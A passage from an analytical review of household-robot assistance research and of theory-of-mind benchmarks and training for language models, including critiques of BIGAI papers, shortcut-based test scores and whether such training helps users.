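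The robot looks at the objects and at the person's recent actions, including whether they succeeded, over five points in time. One neural network estimates the person's current goal and abilities from this. Another uses the estimate to choose what the robot does next. Cao and colleagues trained the first network on about 60,000 short recordings labelled with the right answers, and the second by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards:

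reward = goal reward + λ × emotional reward

The robot earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals. If the person could have managed alone, the emotional term takes away 30, so with λ = 1 needless help costs the robot 10 points overall. (There are also small costs for each step and a penalty for leaving the task unfinished.)

"Emotional" is too strong a name for this term, which depends only on ability. It implies that someone who can open the microwave will resent help even if they are exhausted, and that someone who can't open it yet will welcome help even if they want to keep practising. Yet Cao and colleagues cite the chance to practise and learn as one reason for the project.

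The timing of the penalty turned out to matter. A robot that faced it from the beginning of training helped in only 20% of the cases where the person needed it. The researchers therefore trained the robot to help freely first and added the penalty in a second, shorter phase. They tested the result in ten new kitchens:

| Helper | Tasks finished | Helped when needed | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
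| Random actions | 7% | 6% | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 38% | 0.38 |
| First phase only, no ability estimate | 37% | 38% | 0.38 |
| First phase only | 42% | 41% | 0.41 |
| Both phases, no penalty | 49% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Both phases, with penalty (full model) | 48% | 51% | 0.50 |
| Planner that knows the true goal | 59% | 68% | 0.61 |

The necessity score is meant to measure how much of the robot's help the person needed. Under the published formula, it can't exceed the share of tasks finished, but the full model's necessity score is 0.498 and its share of tasks finished is 0.483, so the reported scores can't have been calculated with that formula. If the scores are still comparable with each other, the penalty made the robot somewhat more selective and barely reduced the share of tasks finished.

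The case for estimating abilities is weaker. Estimating them raised the number of finished tasks from 157 to 176 out of 420, but the difference could be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. The planner in the last row of the table did best on every measure by using the person's goal, apparently without any estimate of ability. Presumably, a person who can't open the microwave stays stuck on that goal, so a robot that helps with the current goal will often help where it's needed, even without identifying why the person is stuck.

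Goals are harder to infer than the paper's reported accuracy of 83.6% suggests. In more than half of the recordings, the right answer was "wait" or "none", and "none" meant that the robot hadn't seen the person at all. If the test recordings had a similar mix, many of the correct answers were easy.

Cao and colleagues also excluded seven of the 21 combinations of task and ability from the tests. In those seven, the person could finish the whole task alone, so restraint mattered most, but the tests could not penalize a robot for interfering.

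Work on household help has continued in simulation, and some of it addresses these gaps. *MindZero* (2026) still has a helper infer goals from what it observes, in apartments it hasn't seen before. *PACT* (2026) instead has the robot ask questions, and uses simulated people whose daily intentions researchers had compared with those of real participants. *HelpMeOut* (2026) tests whether a system notices mistakes in household tasks, rather than whether it can infer goals. Leading language models could often tell after an episode that something had gone wrong, but they rarely caught the error as it happened, when a helper could still have intervened.

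### Learning how someone likes the table

There are many ways to carry out a stated goal, such as tidying the table. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Hohai University and BIGAI, describes a robot that learns which way a particular person prefers. The robot uses in-context learning, so the language model itself (GPT-3.5 Turbo) doesn't change. The system writes down what it has learned about the person and adds this to the model's instructions the next time.

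1. The language model reads the task, the objects and the stored preferences. It sorts the objects into groups and decides roughly what goes on, in or near what.
2. A conventional optimisation program turns this sketch into exact positions, keeping the arrangement neat and checking for collisions and instability.
3. A motion planner works out how the robot should move.
4. If something fails, for instance because the robot tried to put an object into a closed box, the language model gets a description of the problem and revises the plan.
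5. The person can object or simply move things. The language model summarises these corrections as preferences, and condenses them into more general ones when the list gets too long.

Test results support dividing the work between a language model and an optimiser. With only three to five objects on a dining table, an earlier method that used a language model to choose the positions avoided collisions 57% of the time, while the optimiser avoided them every time.

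Li and colleagues compared planning with and without in-context learning on tables with five to ten objects. They scored how closely the preference the system wrote down matched the true one in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. In-context learning raised this score from 0.47 to 0.95 for plain boxes and cylinders, and from 0.39 to 0.86 for everyday objects. The score for applying the preference to a new scene rose from 67 to 85 for the plain shapes, but only from 89 to 93 for everyday objects. The researchers noticed that the language model had already learned many common human preferences, which may explain the smaller gain. In-context learning also made the plans more feasible, raising that score from 11 to 26 for everyday objects. The paper gives no unit for this score, but if it is a percentage, most plans still failed.

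The researchers came up with the preferences themselves, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it. They chose preferences that at least one arrangement could satisfy, so the system never had to tell anyone that their wish was impossible. Participants only rated pictures of the finished scene against a preference they had been given. A real robot arm tidied a table and applied a stated preference to a new one, but this was a demonstration with two sets of objects.

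This approach would be most useful for unspoken corrections, but it is also most likely to go wrong there. Someone who moves a mug to the edge of the table may like it there, or may just be about to drink from it. The tests fix preferences in advance, so every correction is a clue to a preference, whereas in a real kitchen people also move things for other reasons.

### Does a robot need to read minds?

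Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, thinks that roboticists rely too much on inferring hidden mental states. The habit, in this account, rests on three assumptions:

- Behaviour gets its meaning from the inner states that cause it.
- Understanding people means inferring those states.
- The behaviour and its context already contain everything that an uninvolved observer needs.

Jung argues instead that people create meaning together as they respond to each other. A raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person waves back, but may turn out to be a request for directions if they stop and wait. A robot should therefore treat each of its actions as a hypothesis about what is going on, watch how the person takes it, and repair any misunderstanding. Jung doesn't reject theory of mind altogether, but expects robots built on it to plateau.

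*(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) compares how a blind participant looked for a stain on a blanket with help from a person on a video link and from an AI voice agent. The human assistant succeeded by doing things the agent didn't, particularly starting new actions without being asked. This fits Jung's view, but there was only one participant, and a good model of what she needed to know might have prompted the same actions.

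The objection is strongest against *Smart Help*. Whether help feels intrusive depends largely on how it is offered. A robot could reach for the microwave door, pause, and let the person wave it away. Cao and colleagues' robot can't learn from such an exchange, because the penalty for unwelcome help is fixed in advance and the simulated person can't refuse. Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, go further than Jung and want social robotics to abandon theory of mind, which they say treats neurotypical people as the norm and autistic people as deficient. Their main argument doesn't apply directly to *Smart Help*, where the limitations are physical. But the project's reward does include a fixed idea of what disabled people want, and no disabled people took part in the experiments.

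The household-preference system comes closer to what Jung asks for. The robot proposes an arrangement, the person changes it, and the robot tries again. The system still treats preferences as fixed facts to uncover about the person, but it doesn't have to rely on observation alone.

The objection has less force against the pointing model. Jiang and colleagues introduce their problem with a football player who has a split second to warn a teammate about one of three defenders. The players have no time to work out a meaning together, so the warning has to be right the first time. The model also doesn't give the gesture a fixed value, since the gesture's relevance changes with the task and with what the receiver already believes.

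Jung's alternative may also rely on mental states more than it seems to. One example in its favour is a 2016 system for self-driving cars by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, in which the car chooses its moves partly for their effect on other drivers. It predicts how a driver will react using a reward function that the researchers had fitted to demonstrations of human driving, which is close to a model of what the driver wants. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), a study with people who design AI products, takes a middle position. It supports keeping inference because it is computationally practical, but argues that designers should treat mental states as something that shifts with the situation and the person's history.

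A robot that relies on interaction can also miss a person's false beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that the stove is off won't seek the robot's help, and their conversation may show no sign of a problem before the kitchen fills with smoke. To warn them in time, the robot has to notice that their belief is false, as in the test with Sally's marble.

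## Testing and training theory of mind in language models

Researchers can test a language model's reasoning about beliefs separately from its perception by describing a situation and asking what someone in it believes. A household robot, by contrast, can miss a person's false belief either because it misjudges the person or because it can't see the room well. BIGAI first used such text-based tests to argue that the GPT models of the time lacked human social intelligence. A year later, it trained much smaller models that beat a newer GPT model on similar tests, and concluded that a high score is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it seems.

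### Food trucks and detours

In their 2024 comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 75 people and several GPT models two kinds of puzzle, both set on a five-by-five grid map.

In the Inverse Reasoning task, a model must infer a walker's preferences from the route. The walker has a fixed ranking of five food trucks, but only four come on any day, and the walker can see only the neighbouring squares. Suppose the walker finds all four trucks and then returns to an earlier one, Z. The walker must prefer Z to the other three, but didn't stop there the first time, so must have been hoping for the fifth truck. The correct ranking therefore puts the missing truck first, Z second and the other three below.

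Inverse Inverse Planning reverses the roles. The walker is going to restaurant X and wants an onlooker to realise this as early as possible, without walking much further than necessary. In one item, the walker starts near the bottom left, X is in the top row, and a rival restaurant, Y, is next to it in the top right corner. There are four routes to choose from:

- Going right and then up takes six steps, but looks at first like a trip to Y.
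- Starting upward also takes six steps and avoids that impression.
- Keeping well to the left takes eight steps.
- Walking to Y and then leaving it for X takes eight steps, and the onlooker learns the truth only near the end.

Wang and colleagues think the second route, which they call "hybrid", takes the most social skill, because it sends a clear signal with little effort.

Their model of both puzzles applies Bayes' rule repeatedly:

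P₁(goal | route) ∝ P₀(route | goal) × P(goal)

P₂(route | goal) ∝ P₁(goal | route) × P(route)

P₀ describes a walker who ignores the onlooker, P₁ describes an onlooker who infers the goal from the route, and P₂ describes a walker who plans with that inference in mind. P(route) favours short routes. In an invented example, walkers who ignore the onlooker start upward 30% of the time if they want X and 5% of the time if they want Y, and otherwise start to the right. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, the onlooker should think X is 86% likely after an upward start (0.30 / 0.35) and 42% likely after a start to the right (0.70 / 1.65). If both routes are equally long, a walker who wants X and takes this inference into account will start upward 67% of the time instead of 30%.

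The subscripts are the orders of theory of mind. Walkers always have even orders and onlookers odd ones. On this scale "I want a banana" is order 0, "I think he wants a banana" is order 1, and "I think that he thinks that I want a banana" is order 2. (A scout robot that assumes its user is teaching it would be at order 3, although its designers called this level 2.)

Wang and colleagues concluded that people reason at order 2 or above and the GPT models only at order 0. In a batch of 20 route puzzles, people chose the hybrid route half of the time. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, chose it 5% of the time and the shortest route 50%. Another 35% of the time, it chose to go to Y first, which counts as some perspective-taking under the researchers' own scheme, so "order 0" somewhat understates its performance.

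At first sight, the truck puzzles, an order-1 task, fit that summary even less well. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 named the walker's favourite truck in 72% of them, nearly as often as people who read the same text (75%). But it got the whole ranking right in only 21%, against 48% for people. GPT-3.5 named the favourite 59% of the time and never got the whole ranking right. A crude rule of naming the truck where the walker stops would explain this pattern, since that truck is the best guess in two of the three types of puzzle.

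Tests with worked examples give more direct evidence of shortcuts, because GPT-4 seems to have copied the form of the examples. After seeing one worked example, in which the walker goes back to an earlier truck, GPT-4 solved 92% of the puzzles of that type but none of those in which the walker picks the last truck found. People who had read the same example solved 86% and 46% of the two types. With worked examples of all three types, GPT-4's score on the first type fell to about 30%.

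Wang and colleagues also removed most of the social content from the puzzles and trained T5, a small language model, on what was left. It solved about 97% of the truck puzzles but failed every puzzle of a type it hadn't been trained on. A program can therefore learn to solve these puzzles without any concept of a person who wants something. GPT-4 had no such training, so this doesn't show that it solved them the same way. Some of GPT-4's mistakes may not have been social, because it was bad at planning routes on a grid, which is why the researchers gave it four routes to choose from.

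### What newer models can do

These results describe models from 2023, and scores have risen a lot since. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 types of task, most of them adapted from psychology. Llama-2 models from 2023 got about half of the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, got more than 80%. The average model now scores over 90% on many of the kinds of question that earlier tests covered.

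The exception was perception, for instance imagining what a scene looks like from where someone else is standing. The median score there was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The models had to answer with a single letter, without first writing out their reasoning, which may have hurt them most on these questions.

*ZenGen* (2026) introduces a broader test that also covers relationships, power and social norms. The best of 20 models scored 72%. The ZenGen team rewrote questions to make them harder and used models to filter the rewritten questions, so the score shows that models can still improve, but it doesn't show how they compare with people.

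*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that language models can correctly answer questions about a character's beliefs but still struggle to predict what the character will do. For example, a model might correctly say that Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk but fail to predict that she will use it for a latte. A robot helping someone who wrongly believes the stove is off must both recognise that belief and predict that the person is about to leave the house.

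*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) went further and tested whether models could act on beliefs. One simulated agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has to guide another agent to the right box, or mislead that agent, through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. The 11 vision-language models tested did not do this reliably, and instructions to consider the other agent's beliefs didn't help. A hybrid system with a purpose-built theory-of-mind module succeeded in every condition. This supports BIGAI's preference for explicit cognitive architectures only weakly, because Yan had helped to develop the hybrid system and the largest vision-language model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading models have.

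### Training small models to track beliefs

BIGAI's own training experiment also used small models. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The paper first appeared in April 2025 as *ToM-RL*, short for theory of mind and reinforcement learning. The May version has the new title and makes the more sceptical claim that models may be able to pass current tests without simulating anyone's mental states.

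The training set had 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 came from a program that writes stories in the style of the Hi-ToM test, in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, which uses a search algorithm to make its stories difficult for language models. A question's order is the number of nested beliefs in it, which differs from how Wang and colleagues use the term. "Where is the tangerine really?" is order 0, and "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" is order 4. Lu and colleagues trained on orders 0 to 3 and kept order 4 for testing.

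The models had to write their reasoning and then their answer, each between its own markers. A right answer in the right format scored 3 points, a wrong answer in the right format scored −1, and any response in the wrong format scored −3. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. For each question, a model wrote 16 responses, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

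For comparison, Lu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers without being shown any reasoning. The table gives results for the smallest model and for a 7-billion-parameter version that can read very long texts. ToMi is a separate, older set of stories about moved objects.

| Model | Fourth order | Hi-ToM, all orders | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
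| GPT-4o | 46% | 69% | 62% |
| 0.5 billion, before training | 24% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 86% | 71% | 54% |
| 0.5 billion, supervised | 88% | 81% | 78% |
| 7 billion, before training | 18% | 41% | 55% |
| 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| 7 billion, supervised | 94% | 87% | 81% |

Reinforcement learning made the 7-billion model's reasoning better as well as its answers. When Lu and colleagues gave that reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, with the conclusion removed, GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to 77%. In the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the reasoning shrank instead. The 1.5-billion model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score almost doubled, and the smallest models often just repeated the answer or parts of their instructions. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". Together with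 the success of supervised fine-tuning, it is good evidence that these tests don't require a model to work through anyone's beliefs in writing. (A model might still do so internally, which neither result can rule out.)

Fine-tuning on answers had a cost, though. It reduced the models' scores on school mathematics to almost zero, whereas reinforcement learning left them unchanged.

A model could answer the paper's example question about the tangerine without considering what Oliver thinks about anybody. Of the four people named in the question, Chloe leaves the room first and never returns. The tangerine is in the blue pantry when she leaves, and "blue pantry" is the right answer. The model would only need to find which of the four left first and where the tangerine was at that moment. If this rule works in general, naming more people could make a question easier, because the first departure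 would tend to come earlier in the story. Four of the five models that Lu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did score higher on fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole.

### Does the skill transfer?

In July 2025, Sarangi and Salam of NYU Abu Dhabi reported the same oddity and treated it as a warning sign. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), they also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model by reinforcement learning. Before training, it got 66% of first-order Hi-ToM questions right and 34% of fourth-order ones. After training on orders 1 to 3, its scores rose with the order, from 73% on first-order questions to 94% on fourth-order ones, which were not in its training data. This is odd because someone who can work out what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks should have no trouble working out what Oliver thinks. When they trained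 the model on fourth-order questions alone, its first-order score fell to 35%.

Their main experiment used three sources of training questions: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, which consists of conversations that people join and leave. They trained a model on each of the seven possible combinations. Scores rose sharply on the sources used in training, for example from 27% to 92% on FANToM. On OpenToM, a set of stories kept out of training, the seven models scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model. The model trained on FANToM's yes-or-no questions also did no better than before training when it had to list which characters knew something in the same kind of conversation.

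Lu and colleagues varied model size and training method, so they can show that high scores don't depend on written reasoning. But four of their five tests use the same two families of stories as the training, which means they can't show how far the skill extends. The models also improved on the fifth test, ToMi, which was new to them. This is real transfer, but only to more puzzles about moved objects. Sarangi and Salam varied the stories and kept whole tests out of the training, which is the right design for measuring transfer. However, they used a single model and only 900 training questions from each source, so they can't rule out that a larger model or better data would produce a more general skill.

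The choice of data seems to matter. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that spurious patterns alone are enough to score up to 99% on some training tasks. On four datasets without such shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did about 6% better than supervised fine-tuning, and 7% better on average than reinforcement learning without reasoning. Lu and colleagues may therefore have found no advantage for reasoning partly because their stories didn't require it.

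### Reading the room on video

Written stories leave out most of what the 2022 survey calls social perception. BIGAI and several universities, including Peking University and UCLA, addressed this in *R^3-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about 316 short videos of people interacting. In one clip, a man holds out his hand for a handshake and a second man doesn't notice. The first man pretends he was reaching for his own head, and a third man sees through this and pats him on the shoulder.

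For each video, experts mapped how events and mental states cause one another. GPT-4o turned these maps into 4,840 questions, which the experts then checked. GPT-4o also scored highest of the models, at 83%, compared with 91% for people. It was almost as good as people at saying what happened (90% against 92%) but much worse at identifying emotions (65% against 87%).

The researchers also counted how often a model answered every question about a causal chain correctly. GPT-4o did so for 29% of the chains and people for 42%. The researchers regard this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but a chain averages about 14 questions, so even someone who is usually right will often miss one.

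The gap was much wider on 316 questions that volunteers had written: people scored 80% and GPT-4o scored 49%. Prompting GPT-4o to analyse the characters' mental states raised its score to 54%, but the same kind of prompt lowered the scores of several other models. The volunteers had kept only questions that another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong, which makes models look weaker than they would on a random sample. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap is probably out of date, though the finding that questions about emotions are harder than questions about events may hold for longer.

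### Do better scores help people?

Good test results alone are not enough to support BIGAI's case for alignment. If understanding minds makes machines serve people better, a model with a better theory of mind should also be a better conversation partner. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* with four methods of improving theory of mind: BIGAI's reinforcement-learning recipe, supervised fine-tuning, and two kinds of prompt, one asking the model to take the user's perspective and one asking it to anticipate the user's needs.

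They applied the methods to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, but couldn't use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. They also rewrote the training stories in the first person to make them more like a conversation. BIGAI's recipe still raised test scores. Llama's score on a first-person version of ToMi rose from 61% to 81%.

On practical tasks, however, where simulated users wanted help with mathematics, physics, moral questions, programming or editing, none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. Results were better for counselling and emotional support, at least with GPT-4o, whose average rating on one set of conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt. For Llama, BIGAI's method left the average almost unchanged on one set and slightly lowered it on the other.

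Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to chat about a problem such as academic pressure and rank anonymous replies from the versions. The differences in ranking were not significant for either model. The version of Llama trained with BIGAI's method came first in 11% of the rankings, and the untrained version came first in 19%.

This is a poor result for the training methods, but understanding people may still be useful. If the training mostly taught Llama to solve puzzles about moved objects, as Sarangi and Salam's work would suggest, there was little new understanding for users to notice. The models were also well behind the best models of 2026, and three rounds of conversation are not many. So the link between theory of mind and better treatment of people remains largely untested.

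After training with BIGAI's recipe, Llama's ratings for listening rose on both sets of counselling conversations, but its ratings for ethics fell from 5.85 to 5.50 on one and from 5.92 to 5.52 on the other. This is more troubling for BIGAI's argument, because a model that seems more attentive but behaves less ethically is what one would fear if understanding and motivation are separate. However, supervised fine-tuning also lowered the ethics ratings, so the cause may be narrow training in general rather than anything specific to theory of mind.
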